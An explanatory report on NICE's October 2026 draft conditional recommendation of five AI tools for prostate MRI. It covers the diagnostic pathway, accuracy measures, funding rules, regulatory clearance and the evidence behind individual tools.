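# NICE's temporary recommendation of five AI tools for prostate MRI: the evidence required and what follows if it falls short

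## What NICE proposed in October 2026, and the scans it concerns

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) is the public body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) in England on which treatments and technologies to use. On 23 October 2026 it published draft guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) software for magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of the prostate. The software marks places on a scan where cancer may be present. A radiologist, a doctor who interprets medical images, then decides what to report.

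NICE proposes a conditional recommendation for five of these tools, which would let the NHS use them for two years while specified evidence on their value is gathered. The five are AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR, DeepHealth Prostate, ProstatID, Prostate Intelligence (Pi) and QP-Prostate. Two others, hProstate and mdprostate, need more research, according to *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use*, from the trade news site pharmaphorum.

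NICE has proposed using the five tools during the two-year period, as Patient Safety Learning's *AI tools could spot prostate cancer more accurately, says NICE* (2026) reports, and the evidence is still to come. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) mistakenly lists them as recommended "following" that period.

### The draft and its timetable

The document is draft guidance and an "early use assessment", according to its full title as given in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*. An early use assessment is NICE's quick evaluation of a promising technology with limited NHS use or limited evidence. NICE published an evidence generation plan with it, which lists the gaps in the evidence and how to fill them. Both documents opened for comment on 23 October.

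The draft recommendations came out ten weeks after the consultation was due to start. The provisional schedule on NICE's project page put the first committee meeting on 15 July 2026, the consultation from 11 August to 1 September, a second meeting (if needed) on 16 September and final publication on 12 November. With the three weeks for comments first planned, the consultation would have ended on 13 November, the day after the final guidance was due. On 2 December Healthcare Today was still describing the guidance as a draft. Extrapolating from the spacing of the original schedule would put final publication in late January 2027.

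The recommendations can change before then. The consultation page for an earlier NICE project on colonoscopy, *AI technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps*, set out the usual sequence. The committee may meet again to consider the comments. It then prepares a final draft, which goes through a resolution process before NICE finalises the guidance.

### From blood test to biopsy

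The proposal concerns one step in a longer series of tests. NICE described that series in March 2026 in the project's scope, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI* (2026). A scope sets out what an assessment will cover.

A man of 71 is close to the age at which prostate cancer is most often diagnosed. His general practitioner (GP) may offer him a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein made by the prostate. Cancer can raise the PSA level, but so can an enlarged or inflamed prostate. The GP may also feel the prostate through the rectum, although the British Association of Urological Surgeons and the charity Prostate Cancer UK now discourage this.

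If the PSA level is high, the next test is usually an MRI scan. NICE's clinical guideline makes it the first investigation for people whose suspected cancer seems confined to the prostate and who could have radical treatment, meaning treatment intended to cure. The guideline specifies multiparametric MRI, which combines three kinds of image:

- T2-weighted images show the anatomy of the gland.
- Diffusion-weighted images show how freely water moves through the tissue. Densely packed tumour cells restrict it.
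- Dynamic contrast-enhanced images follow an injected contrast agent through the gland. Tumours often take it up quickly.

Biparametric MRI leaves out the contrast images used in multiparametric MRI, so patients need no injection and have a shorter appointment. Some centres now use it instead, and NICE's assessment covers both types of scan.

In most cases a single radiologist reads the scan and scores it from 1 to 5. Many radiologists use the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System (PI-RADS), an international scheme, and others use a five-point Likert scale. On both, 1 means significant cancer is very unlikely and 5 means it is very likely. Men whose scans score 3 or more should be offered a biopsy, and those with a 1 or 2 can still choose to have one after discussing the risks and benefits. A score of 3 is borderline, and European urology guidelines suggest considering it together with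 PSA density, the PSA level divided by the size of the prostate.

At the biopsy, a urologist or specialist nurse uses the MRI findings to decide where to take small cores of tissue with a needle. A pathologist then examines the cores under a microscope. If they contain no cancer but the scan scored 3 or more, a team of specialists should discuss whether to repeat the biopsy. If they contain cancer, the pathologist grades it by how abnormal the tissue looks, as a Gleason score or a Grade Group. Doctors combine the grade with the PSA level and the stage of the disease to assign the man a risk category. His options may include surgery to remove the prostate, radiotherapy or active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it progresses.

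### What counts as a good reading

Many prostate cancers grow so slowly that they would never harm the man who has them. The scan is therefore meant to find clinically significant cancer, which is likely enough to cause harm that it may need treatment. Researchers usually define it by grade on biopsy, and many set the threshold at Grade Group 2 or higher. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis. It can lead to repeat tests, biopsies and treatments with lasting complications, so a tool that finds more cancer does not necessarily benefit patients.

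Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reading distinguishes men with clinically significant cancer from men without it. Sensitivity is the share of men with such cancer whom the reading flags, and specificity is the share of men without it whom the reading clears.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 men have a scan and 80 of them have clinically significant cancer. The radiologist scores 72 of those 80 at 3 or more, so sensitivity is 72/80, or 90%. Of the other 120 men, 78 score 1 or 2, so specificity is 78/120, or 65%. The remaining 42 are offered a biopsy that will find no significant cancer, and the other eight men with significant cancer may go home without one.

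Changing the score at which men are offered a biopsy improves one measure but worsens the other. If the hospital offered biopsies only to men with a score of 4 or more, fewer than 42 men would have an unnecessary one, but more than eight cancers would probably be missed. A claim that software raises sensitivity therefore means little without the specificity. Researchers often summarise the trade-off in one number, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen man with the disease receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen man without it. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing, and 100% means perfect ranking.

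Another useful figure is the share of flagged men who have cancer, or of flagged lesions that are cancerous. In the invented example it is 72 out of 114, or 63%. *Requirements for AI Development and Reporting for MRI Prostate Cancer Detection* (2025), guidance from the committee behind PI-RADS, gives a range of 40% to 70% for lesions with a score of 4 or higher, so even a high score is often a false alarm.

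All these measures need a reference standard, a later finding used to judge whether a reading was right. NICE's assessment uses the outcome of further investigations, such as a biopsy. This works well for men who have a biopsy, but a man who scores 2 and declines one has no tissue result, and a cancer the scan missed may go undetected for years. Missed cancers are therefore harder to count than false alarms.

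### What the software does to a scan

After the scan, the images go to the hospital's digital archive in a standard format, and the software analyses them on a local server or in the cloud, depending on the product. According to NICE, all seven tools can perform the same four tasks.

The software first outlines the prostate on the images, a task called segmentation. The outline gives the volume of the gland, which the radiologist needs to calculate PSA density and would otherwise have to measure. Next, the software marks regions that look suspicious and classifies the risk that they are cancer. Some products also display a heat map, with colours over the suspect areas. Finally, the software drafts a summary report. These descriptions come largely from manufacturers and experts, and NICE did not check them independently.

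The radiologist reads the scan with this output in view and makes the final decision. NICE compares this AI-assisted reading with standard care, in which a qualified radiologist reads the scan without AI. Holmes, McCool and colleagues (2026) set out the protocol for the independent evidence review at the York Health Economics Consortium in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect prostate cancer on MRI*. The protocol excludes AI that works without a health professional. It allows studies comparing the software alone with a radiologist only if evidence on radiologists using the software is scarce.

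None of the tools learns from the patients it is used on, and its algorithm changes only when the maker issues a new version. An update can alter performance, so results from a study of an older version may not apply to the one a hospital is using. This is a practical concern because makers could issue updates during the two-year period ahead.

The scope lists the makers, the scans each tool accepts and the products the NHS was already using in March 2026. It names DeepHealth's product as Prostate Suite, previously Quantib Prostate.

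| Tool | Maker | Scans accepted | In NHS use, March 2026 | Draft advice, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR | Siemens Healthineers | Both types; contrast images not included | Yes | Use for two years |
| DeepHealth Prostate | DeepHealth | Both types | Not listed | Use for two years |
| ProstatID | Bot Image | Multiparametric; biparametric if image quality is sufficient | Not listed | Use for two years |
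| Prostate Intelligence (Pi) | Lucida Medical | Both types, including contrast images | Yes | Use for two years |
| QP-Prostate | Quibim | Both types, with contrast analysis | Yes | Use for two years |
| hProstate | hevi AI | Biparametric | Not listed | More research |
| mdprostate | mediaire | Contrast images optional | Not listed | More research |

Hospitals can use the same software to check a radiologist's judgement, to make reports faster or more uniform, or to triage scans. In triage, the software analyses each scan as it arrives and moves the most worrying to the front of the queue. In October 2025, Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025) described plans for an NHS England-funded pilot of Pi at up to 15 hospitals. Leeds Teaching Hospitals was to test a rapid "one-day diagnostics" pathway in 2026.

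The risks also depend on how a hospital fits the software into its routine. In an analysis covered by AuntMinnieEurope's *What does it take to implement AI into prostate MRI workflow?*, Padhani and Papanikolaou compared several arrangements, including AI as decision support. They warned of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion too readily, and of missed diagnoses and overdiagnosis. Experts who advised NICE also worried that radiologists who rely on the software may lose some of their own skill. Requiring the radiologist to make the decision is a safeguard only if the radiologist is able and willing to disagree with the software.

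### The uses NICE left out

The assessment covers people with suspected cancer that seems confined to the prostate, who are having their first diagnostic MRI and have not had a biopsy. NICE excluded screening people without symptoms, active surveillance of a known cancer, and checking for recurrence after treatment.

ProstatID and the DeepHealth product are intended for adults with a family history of prostate cancer as well as those suspected of having it, which is a wider group than NICE considered. A hospital that used either product on men outside NICE's group might be following the manufacturer's instructions, but it could not cite NICE's assessment as support.

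One study gives some reason to keep the groups apart. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Software for Prostate MRI Offer Consistent Performance*, reported on a study of prostate MRI software in 600 patients. The AUC for clinically significant cancer was 81.3% overall and significantly lower in men under active surveillance. A single study of one program doesn't establish that the five tools would also perform worse in these men, but it does show that an overall figure can hide poorer performance in a particular group of patients.

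The same caution applies to some people within the group NICE did include. According to the scope, the data behind the software may under-represent some groups, including people from Black African or Caribbean backgrounds, who have a higher risk of prostate cancer, and people aged 40 or below. Metal hip implants can also spoil the images, and several makers advise against using their tools after prostate surgery or soon after a biopsy.

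### The need NICE saw

Prostate cancer is the most commonly diagnosed cancer in England. NICE reports over 56,000 diagnoses and more than 10,000 deaths a year. Other counts differ by year and area. National Health Executive's *NICE backs AI prostate cancer detection tools for NHS use* gives more than 58,000 new cases in England in 2023. The draft scope for a separate NICE project, *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026), gives more than 64,000 a year for the whole UK. Almost everyone diagnosed at the earliest stage lives for at least five years, compared with about 53% of those diagnosed at the latest stage.

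Demand for scans has grown faster than the capacity to read them. Hospitals now scan men before a biopsy, which spares some of them the procedure but sends more work to radiology departments that were already short of staff. Reports can take a long time, and the delay varies from place to place. Radiologists tend to read scans in the order they were taken, because no one can tell which are urgent before looking at them, so a man with an obvious tumour can wait behind several men with healthy prostates.

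These delays count against the Faster Diagnosis Standard, a national target under which patients urgently referred for suspected cancer should have an answer within 28 days. NHS trusts had to meet this for 75% of patients from October 2021, rising to 80% by March 2026. Between October 2021 and June 2024, only 29% of the urological referrals that ended in a cancer diagnosis met the 28 days. That is far below the target, although the two percentages are not quite comparable. The target also counts people in whom doctors rule out cancer, often with fewer tests, and the 29% includes other urological cancers.

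Prostate Cancer UK's *Prostate cancer secondary care workforce report* found that between November 2022 and November 2024 trusts also missed the standard of 62 days from urgent GP referral to treatment for urological cancers. The charity thinks workforce problems contribute to this, but says other factors may too.

NHS England's recommended timetable allows nine days from GP referral to complete the scan and any biopsy, and five more for the pathology result. Reading the scan is only one task within those 14 days, and doing it faster does not shorten the wait for a scanner, a biopsy appointment or a pathologist. Triage might help more, since it would bring forward the men most likely to need a biopsy, whose tissue then takes time to analyse. One aim of the two years is to establish whether triage shortens the whole route to diagnosis.

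Besides speed, the case for the tools rested on problems with how scans are read and reported. Radiologists differ in how accurately they read prostate scans, especially borderline ones, and the NHS has too few who specialise in urological imaging. Some rural and underserved areas may have none. NICE also heard that some clinicians, when uncertain, may overstate the risk so that a patient gets a biopsy. Reports also vary in format, and if a lesion's location is described unclearly, the biopsy needle can end up in the wrong part of the prostate.

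According to Patient Safety Learning, the committee concluded that the tools could make readings more accurate and consistent, particularly in settings without specialist expertise. That is plausible because less experienced readers have more to gain from a second opinion, though they are also less likely to notice when it is wrong. Prabhakar Rajan, a professor of urology at Queen Mary University of London, told the Science Media Centre that promising performance in spotting abnormalities does not show that patients fare better, and that evidence of better outcomes "remains limited".

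## What a conditional recommendation permits and what it does not

The limited evidence is also why NICE allowed use of the tools only on condition that more is gathered, as Rajan explained to the Science Media Centre. NICE has a standard recommendation for this situation, one of four it can give on any medicine or health technology. In 2024 it cut the 33 wordings used across its programmes to these four so that readers could understand them quickly.

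### The four kinds of advice

For devices, diagnostics and software, NICE (2025) sets out the tests in its HealthTech programme manual, the rulebook for these assessments.

| NICE's advice | When a committee gives it | Who may pay |
|---|---|---|
| Can be used | There is enough evidence of benefit and value for money | The NHS, from core funding |
| Can be used during the evidence generation period | The technology has plausible potential to meet an unmet need and offer value for money, and the NHS can manage the risks | The NHS, from core funding, for a fixed time |
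| More research is needed | It is too uncertain whether the technology would meet the need or offer value for money | The maker, a research budget or non-core NHS funding |
| Should not be used | The technology will not meet the need or offer value for money, for example because of safety problems or poor performance | Not applicable |

The draft puts the five tools in the second row and hProstate and mdprostate in the third. An early-use assessment cannot lead to the first-row recommendation, "can be used", however good the evidence, so the committee gave the five tools the most favourable recommendation it could. Routine use would require a later, fuller assessment.

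Under *3 Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a chapter of NICE's manual, the committee considers whether a technology could plausibly meet the need and offer value for money, and how far the NHS can manage the clinical, financial and organisational risks of early use. The committee should be more confident of value for money where the NHS would face large costs that it could not recover if the advice later changed. This probably favours software, since a hospital can drop a licence more easily than it can return a scanner, though it could not recover the money spent on connecting the software to the image archive and training staff.

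Plausible potential is a much lower standard than routine use requires. For routine use, a committee normally looks at the cost of each quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained, where one QALY equals one year in full health. The December 2025 version of the manual gives a usual range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and a technology needs a stronger case as its cost per QALY rises through and above that range. In an early-use assessment, the reviewers can shorten the literature search and need not appraise every study in full. They can also use intermediate outcomes where data on final ones are scarce, and base economic estimates on larger assumptions than NICE would usually accept. A conditional recommendation therefore means that NICE thinks a tool may well prove worthwhile, although nobody has yet shown that it is.

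The committee must also list the gaps in the evidence that matter most to a future decision. Researchers should be able to close these gaps within three years of publication, except in unusual cases, and the draft allows two years. The committee judges each product separately and does not normally credit one product with another's results, so seven tools that perform the same four tasks could receive different advice.

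### Why NICE chose an early-use assessment

NICE matches the type of assessment to the stage a product has reached. Early-use assessments are for products that have limited use and evidence but could meet a pressing national need. These products have usually received regulatory approval recently or are still awaiting it. Routine-use assessments require more evidence. Existing-use assessments cover groups of similar products, at least some of them already established in the NHS, and help hospitals decide which to buy.

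NICE selected prostate MRI software as a topic in October 2025, when its prioritisation board thought the software looked useful and might improve diagnosis. After a workshop on 16 March 2026, NICE announced the early-use route in the final scope. It explained the choice in general terms, describing the route as a way to give patients early access to promising technology that needs further evidence.

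The scope fits the criteria. The NHS already used three of the seven tools, but standard care was still a radiologist reading the scan without AI, so an existing-use assessment would have been premature. The unmet need was the shortage of radiologists. One part of DeepHealth's product was also awaiting regulatory approval.

### Clearance to sell is a separate matter

A medical device needs regulatory clearance before its maker can sell it for use on patients. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees this in the UK. A cleared device usually carries a UK Conformity Assessed (UKCA) mark or a CE mark, the European equivalent. Clearance concerns whether the device is safe and performs as its maker intends, whereas NICE considers whether the NHS should spend money on it.

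The marks also carry a risk class, from I (lowest) to III (highest), with IIa and IIb in between. NICE recorded each tool's position in March 2026, along with the patients its maker intends it for.

| Tool | Mark and class | Intended patients |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Rad Companion Prostate MR | CE, IIb | Adults over 21 with suspected prostate cancer |
| DeepHealth Prostate | CE, IIb, for Quantib Prostate; ProstateAI awaiting approval | Adults with suspected prostate cancer or a family history of it |
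| ProstatID | UKCA, IIb | Adults with suspected prostate cancer or a family history of it |
| Prostate Intelligence (Pi) | CE, IIb | Males aged 21 and over with suspected prostate cancer |
| QP-Prostate | UKCA, IIa; CE, IIb | People over 18 with suspected prostate cancer |
| hProstate | CE, IIa | No information |
| mdprostate | CE, IIb | People aged 35 to 99 with suspected prostate cancer |

Regulatory clearance does not explain why NICE would let hospitals use five of the tools but wants more research on the other two. mdprostate, one of the two, has the same CE mark and class as Pi, one of the five. A maker can truthfully advertise a CE mark without having shown that its product saves time, prevents biopsies or is worth its price.

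NICE's support does not replace a missing mark either. NICE can include a product in a scope before it is cleared, but it does not issue guidance on uses outside the product's approved purpose. A hospital buying the DeepHealth product should therefore check that the mark covers the version it is being offered, including all its components. The rules on clearance may change. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), published in September, sets out recommendations for a future framework.

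### Whether a hospital must buy, and who pays

Under the manual, a technology with a conditional recommendation is available "as an option", so no hospital has to buy any of the five tools.

NICE's technology appraisals, which have mostly dealt with medicines, oblige the NHS to pay for what they recommend. The MRI tools were assessed under the HealthTech programme, whose ordinary guidance does not carry that duty. A NICE board paper of July 2025 described plans to make funding mandatory for selected health technologies, with technology appraisal recommendations as the agreed means. That step would be unnecessary if HealthTech guidance already obliged the NHS to pay.

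The pharmaphorum article reported that hospitals could use the tools "with NHS funding", which is accurate if it means that a hospital may pay from NHS money. The article also called NICE a "reimbursement authority", but the recommendation brings no new grant or promise to refund the cost. The manual's term is "core NHS funding", as distinct from money from companies, research budgets and non-core NHS sources. In practice, core funding means the budgets that pay for ordinary care, so a radiology department that wants Pi has to find the licence fee alongside its other costs.

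National Health Executive wrote that NICE had proposed the tools "should be made available across the NHS". That wording is closer to the manual's description of technologies recommended for routine use, which should be routinely available. But availability of the five tools will depend on which hospitals choose to buy them.

The permission still has some value, because a manager asked to approve the purchase can cite NICE's advice that core funding is an appropriate source. The manager could not do this for hProstate or mdprostate. Generating evidence adds to the cost of the licence, but makers are responsible for organising the money for it, so the hospital's budget is not meant to cover everything.

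### Pilots and drug agreements

A local pilot can put the same software in the same hospital on different terms. The pilot of Pi mentioned earlier is one of seven projects sharing £14 million from the NHS Cancer Programme's Innovation Open Call, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer faster*. It has its own budget, selected sites and a set number of scans, around 10,000. In the planned pathway described by Health Tech World's *NHS to pilot AI giving same-day prostate cancer results* (2025), men whom the software rates as high risk would go straight to a radiologist and have a biopsy immediately, and men with clear results would be told the same day.

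QP-Prostate reached the NHS in a similar way. Its maker, Quibim, announced a deployment at seven UK hospitals through the Small Business Research Initiative, which gives the NHS access to companies with mature technologies.

Neither project needed a NICE recommendation. Once final, a conditional recommendation applies to any NHS hospital in England that meets its terms, including those that no pilot selected. It provides no funding. It also does not prescribe a new pathway, so a hospital could buy Pi and keep its appointments as they were. Results from a pilot may help fill the evidence gaps NICE has identified, but taking part in one does not by itself meet NICE's conditions.

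A closer comparison is managed access, which lets the NHS in England use a promising drug for a limited period under an agreement. NICE's example is etranacogene dezaparvovec, a treatment for haemophilia B. Both arrangements can give patients early access while doubts remain. But managed access is part of technology appraisals and NICE's parallel process for highly specialised treatments. The MRI tools instead have an evidence generation plan, which leaves each maker to design and organise the studies. A patient cannot assume that a hospital will offer one of the tools as it might offer a drug in managed access.

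### The funded route for biopsy slides

Other prostate cancer software is in a NICE programme that can lead to guaranteed funding. In July 2025 NICE announced that selected devices, diagnostics and digital tools would get the same funding guarantees as medicines. The resulting national health tech access programme began in February 2026. Its first topics included capsule sponge tests for oesophageal cancer and AI tools for prostate and breast cancer, according to HTN's *NICE launches national health tech access programme to support tech roll-out*.

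The prostate tools in the programme help pathologists examine biopsy samples and are unrelated to MRI. NICE's final scope, issued in April 2026, covers software that analyses digital images of tissue from needle biopsies. To qualify, a product must at least detect cancer, grade it and measure how much of each core the cancer occupies. A pathologist oversees the result, much as a radiologist does with the MRI tools.

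NICE is carrying out a technology appraisal of the slide software's clinical and cost effectiveness. If NICE recommends the software for use, the NHS will have to fund it. Jonathan Benger, NICE's chief executive, presented the programme as a way to end the "postcode lottery" in access to health technology. But under the conditional recommendation for the MRI tools, two neighbouring hospitals could still make different decisions about software for reading prostate scans, even if both had to fund software for reading biopsies.

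A funding duty would not remove every obstacle. The slide software works only on digital images, and although about 80% of acute and specialist trusts use them for primary diagnosis, only about 51 trusts report more than half their cases digitally. NICE could also decide against the products after appraising them. The slide tools' route offers a larger reward and sets a stricter test, but NICE's choice of that route does not show that they are better than the MRI tools.

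### What a hospital accepts by using a tool

The manual sets several non-financial conditions on use. The NHS should use a tool during the two years only if the evidence in NICE's plan is being generated. It must also use the tool only for the group of patients and the type of scan that NICE assessed. The committee can add safeguards, such as special safety monitoring, which it presents with the recommendation.

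Adrian Hayter, NICE's chief medical officer, told Healthcare Today that the tools are also meant to support radiologists, not replace them. A hospital that let the software clear scans without a radiologist would be using it in a way NICE did not assess.

Hospitals also face a commercial risk, because NICE will review its advice after the evidence generation period and may change it. The manual tells them to consider this when they negotiate licence costs and contract length. For example, if NICE published final guidance in January 2027 and a hospital signed a five-year licence that month, the hospital could still be paying in 2031 for a tool that NICE stopped supporting in 2029. A shorter contract, or one with a break clause tied to NICE's decision, would avoid this.

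### Four harder cases

The draft does not require a hospital that was already using AI-Rad Companion before October 2026 to stop, but it is not yet a final recommendation that the hospital can rely on. Once the guidance is final, the hospital could continue on the same terms as a new user, including the condition about evidence. In an earlier draft on MRI fusion biopsy systems, which combine MRI with live ultrasound to help a doctor guide the needle, NICE thought the evidence was too weak for routine adoption. It still proposed that centres already using the systems could continue, and encouraged them to collect data. That precedent does not bind the committee here.

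A hospital that wants mdprostate has fewer options. The software has a CE mark, so the obstacle is NICE's advice on spending. Under the manual, only money from the maker, mediaire, from research or from non-core NHS sources may fund the use NICE assessed. The hospital could therefore join a study, or mediaire could supply the software at its own expense. NICE's general explanation of its advice is stricter and confines such technologies to research. A free licence for routine reading of scans would fit the manual's wording on funding but conflict with that explanation, whereas a proper study would satisfy both. mediaire cannot count on new data to change the outcome before the guidance is final, because at this stage NICE accepts new evidence only if the committee requests it or NICE agrees in writing to a stakeholder's request.

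The recommendation does not cover men under active surveillance, because NICE left them out of its assessment. The makers' stated purposes may not cover them either, since their cancer is already known rather than suspected. A hospital that buys one of the five tools and wants to use it on these men would need to check the product's instructions and justify the use on its own evidence.

In the study that Hall reported, the software was less accurate in men under active surveillance. The study tested syngo.via Prostate MR, a Siemens Healthineers product that is not among the seven. The AUC was 83.2% in 358 men who had never had a biopsy and 70.7% in 123 men under surveillance. Specificity in the surveillance group was as low as 32%, which means that the software flagged about two in three of the men without clinically significant cancer. A hospital that sets its software to analyse every prostate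 MRI on arrival will also analyse surveillance scans unless someone filters them out. According to Digital Health, the Pi pilot includes decisions about whether newly diagnosed men should start surveillance, but these decisions draw on a man's first scan, a type of scan that NICE did assess.

The rules are least clear for a hospital that uses a recommended tool and collects no data. NICE requires that the planned evidence "is being generated", but does not specify who must generate it. This could mean strictly that every hospital using the tool must contribute, or more loosely that it is enough for the maker to be running suitable studies somewhere in the NHS.

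The manual's process chapter, NICE's *1 Processes for developing guidance in the HealthTech programme*, supports the looser reading. Makers are responsible for filling the evidence gaps, and they choose the NHS sites that will produce the evidence. That choice would mean little if every user had to take part. NICE also checks progress with the makers and can withdraw a recommendation if a company does not engage, but the chapter describes no similar check on individual hospitals. However, NICE's sample wording for this type of advice, about a device called Kurin Lock, allows use only "alongside evidence generation", which could mean that each hospital should collect data as it uses the device.

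A hospital that collects no data of its own is probably within the recommendation if the maker's studies are under way elsewhere, and outside it if there are none. Hospitals would be sensible to ask the maker for a list of study sites before signing a contract. NICE could clarify in the final guidance whether each hospital must contribute data. If NICE does not, hospitals will have an incentive to leave data collection to others. If too many do so, a tool could lose its recommendation everywhere, including at the hospitals that collected data.

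## What was known about the seven tools, and why five were accepted

NICE based its judgement of each tool on the York Health Economics Consortium's review of the evidence. The group completed its protocol on 26 March 2026, less than four months before the date NICE had set for the committee's first meeting. In that time it had to find the studies of the seven tools, build an economic model and write up the results.

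### How the York group planned its review

The group asked whether the tools work and whether they are worth their cost for the patients in NICE's scope. It also identified four possible benefits of the software: more accurate readings, a shorter wait for a report for those most likely to need a biopsy, clearer and more consistent reports, and less radiologist time per scan. A product could deliver one of these without the others. Software that measures the prostate quickly, for instance, saves time even if it never finds a cancer the radiologist would have missed.

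According to the group's protocol for NICE, three kinds of study could count as clinical evidence:

- Randomised controlled trials, which assign patients or scans to AI-assisted reading or standard care by chance.
- Diagnostic accuracy studies, which compare readings with a reference standard such as biopsy.
- Other comparative studies, in which researchers compare groups without assigning them at random.

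If there were too many studies to cover, the group would prioritise trials, accuracy studies and prospective comparisons. A prospective study enrols patients and then follows them, whereas a retrospective one uses existing scans and records. The group accepted only studies in English from 2020 onwards, because its early searches and the makers' websites indicated that the tools came into use from that year. It accepted conference abstracts only from 2023.

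The group searched for each tool and maker by name, but "Prostate Health" and "Prostate MR" returned so many irrelevant papers that it had to add terms for MRI and AI. "Prostate Health" is the protocol's name for DeepHealth Prostate, which is also called Prostate Suite and Quantib Prostate. Anyone checking the evidence for this product needs to search under all four names and confirm which version each study tested.

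The group planned to use several shortcuts allowed in an early-use assessment. One reviewer would screen the titles and abstracts, and a second would check a tenth of them. The group would not carry out a formal risk-of-bias assessment, in which reviewers score each study against a checklist of design faults, but it would discuss any concerns about the main studies and how well their results might apply to the NHS. It planned to describe the results in tables and prose. That is reasonable for seven different products, but readers must then weigh weak studies against strong ones largely from the reviewers' description.

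If there was too little evidence, the group could also use studies of other products and studies of the software alone. It could use studies without a comparison group for questions such as how often the software fails to process a scan. The kind of evidence could therefore differ considerably from one tool to another, which matters when reading the external assessment report.

### What the economic model had to weigh

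The group planned a spreadsheet model of the costs and effects for the NHS and publicly funded social care. It left open whether this would be a cost-utility analysis, which measures health gains in QALYs, or a cost comparison, which suits options with similar health effects. The costs would include the software and its connection to the image archive, data storage, training, staff time, biopsies and their complications, and cancer treatment. Companies may charge once, per scan, per year or per site, and the group planned to use the model to explore these arrangements where companies supplied the data.

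In an invented example, a hospital reads 1,000 scans a year and pays £25 a scan for the software, or £25,000 in all. The software saves a radiologist three minutes per scan, or 50 hours a year, worth £6,000 at £120 an hour. If a biopsy costs £500, the software would have to prevent 38 of them to cover the remaining £19,000. If it led to 38 extra biopsies, the net cost would double from £19,000 to £38,000. The £6,000 is a real saving only if the department puts the 50 hours to use.

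Health gains are harder to estimate. Prostate cancer often develops slowly, and if the tools came into use only from 2020, they have had little time to affect survival. A model can estimate the gains by assuming how a cancer would have progressed if doctors had found it sooner or later, but the estimate depends heavily on those assumptions, even if the accuracy figures used in the model are precise.

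The protocol warned that the group might be unable to quantify three issues: differences between the populations used to train the algorithms, differences between hospital IT systems, and the detection and treatment of clinically insignificant cancer. Leaving out the third could bias the result towards tools that flag more men, because they would get credit for the additional dangerous cancers they found, while the harm to men treated for harmless ones would appear only in the written discussion.

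Neither pharmaphorum nor Healthcare Today reported a price or a cost per QALY in their coverage of the draft. However, the committee could not have backed any of the five tools without thinking that the tool could plausibly offer value for money.

### Why accurate software does not guarantee an accurate reading

NICE wants to know how well radiologists perform with the software. Many studies of prostate AI instead test the software by itself, which is easier. The results can differ widely because radiologists decide what to do when they disagree with the software.

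In the earlier invented example, 80 of 200 men had clinically significant cancer. The radiologist flagged 72 of them and also flagged 42 of the 120 men without it. Suppose that software, working alone, flags 74 of the 80 and 50 of the 120. It catches five of the eight cancers that the radiologist missed but misses three that the radiologist caught. Of the 50 men it wrongly flags, the radiologist also flagged 30 but not the other 20. The combined result depends on how the radiologist settles the cases where the two readings differ.

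| How the radiologist uses the software | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity | False alarms | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not use it | 72 of 80 | 90% | 42 of 120 | 65% |
| Flags a man if either of them is suspicious | 77 of 80 | 96% | 62 of 120 | 48% |
| Flags a man only if both are suspicious | 69 of 80 | 86% | 30 of 120 | 75% |
| Settles every disagreement correctly | 77 of 80 | 96% | 30 of 120 | 75% |
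| Settles every disagreement wrongly | 69 of 80 | 86% | 62 of 120 | 48% |

The software is the same in the last four rows. Its sensitivity of 92.5% and specificity of 58% when used alone don't show which row a real department would resemble. A good radiologist using the software could do better than either alone, but one who deferred to it when it was wrong could end up with lower sensitivity and specificity than without it.

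To find out, researchers have to give radiologists the output and compare their readings with and without it. Even then, a radiologist who reads old scans for an experiment knows that no patient's treatment depends on the answer, and may not work as quickly or as cautiously as in a busy clinic. The York group planned to look for evidence on whether the software helps specialists and less experienced readers to different degrees, which bears on the hope that it will help hospitals without specialists.

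Triage is an exception. The software's own accuracy is the right thing to measure there, because it sorts the queue before a radiologist has seen the scans and can correct it. Mistakes at this stage also do less damage, since a scan wrongly rated as low risk waits longer but a radiologist still reads it. Anastasia Chalkidou, who directs NICE's HealthTech programme, told Healthcare Today that the tools could help identify scans that need priority review. A study of the software alone could support that claim, but it would show little about whether the tools make radiologists more accurate.

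### The studies, tool by tool

**Prostate Intelligence (Pi), from Lucida Medical.** Giganti, Moreira da Silva and colleagues published the main NHS study, PAIR-1, in February 2025 as *AI-powered prostate cancer detection*. This validation study tested the finished software on a separate set of scans from several hospitals and several scanners. That is useful for NICE because scanners render the same tissue differently, and software that works on one may do less well on another. The authors include clinicians from NHS hospitals in London, Cambridge, Truro and Bath.

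The authors also include Lucida staff. One of them, Lucy Davies, was the company's vice president of clinical when the NHS pilot of Pi was announced, according to Digital Health. Makers often take part in studies of their own devices, and outside researchers may depend on them for access, but their involvement makes independent confirmation more valuable.

An earlier conference abstract does not provide that confirmation. In *AI for prostate MRI*, Shah, Moreira da Silva and colleagues presented results from a "large multi-centre, multi-vendor external validation study". Five of the 22 authors worked at Lucida, and all 22 also co-wrote the later paper, which has 35 authors. The two should probably be treated as one line of evidence. PAIR-1 is also a validation study, so it is mainly evidence about what the software can detect, and less about what radiologists do with the result.

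DeepHealth announced a new study of **DeepHealth Prostate** in October 2026, covered in Imaging Technology News' *MRI Study Shows AI Could Help Avoid Prostate Biopsies* (2026). Researchers analysed existing scans of 787 men with suspected prostate cancer, 380 of whom had clinically significant cancer. The scans were taken between 2014 and 2025 in Germany, the Netherlands and the United States, on machines from five manufacturers. Combining the radiologist's assessment with the software's could have reduced biopsies by 18.9%, with a sensitivity of 98.4%.

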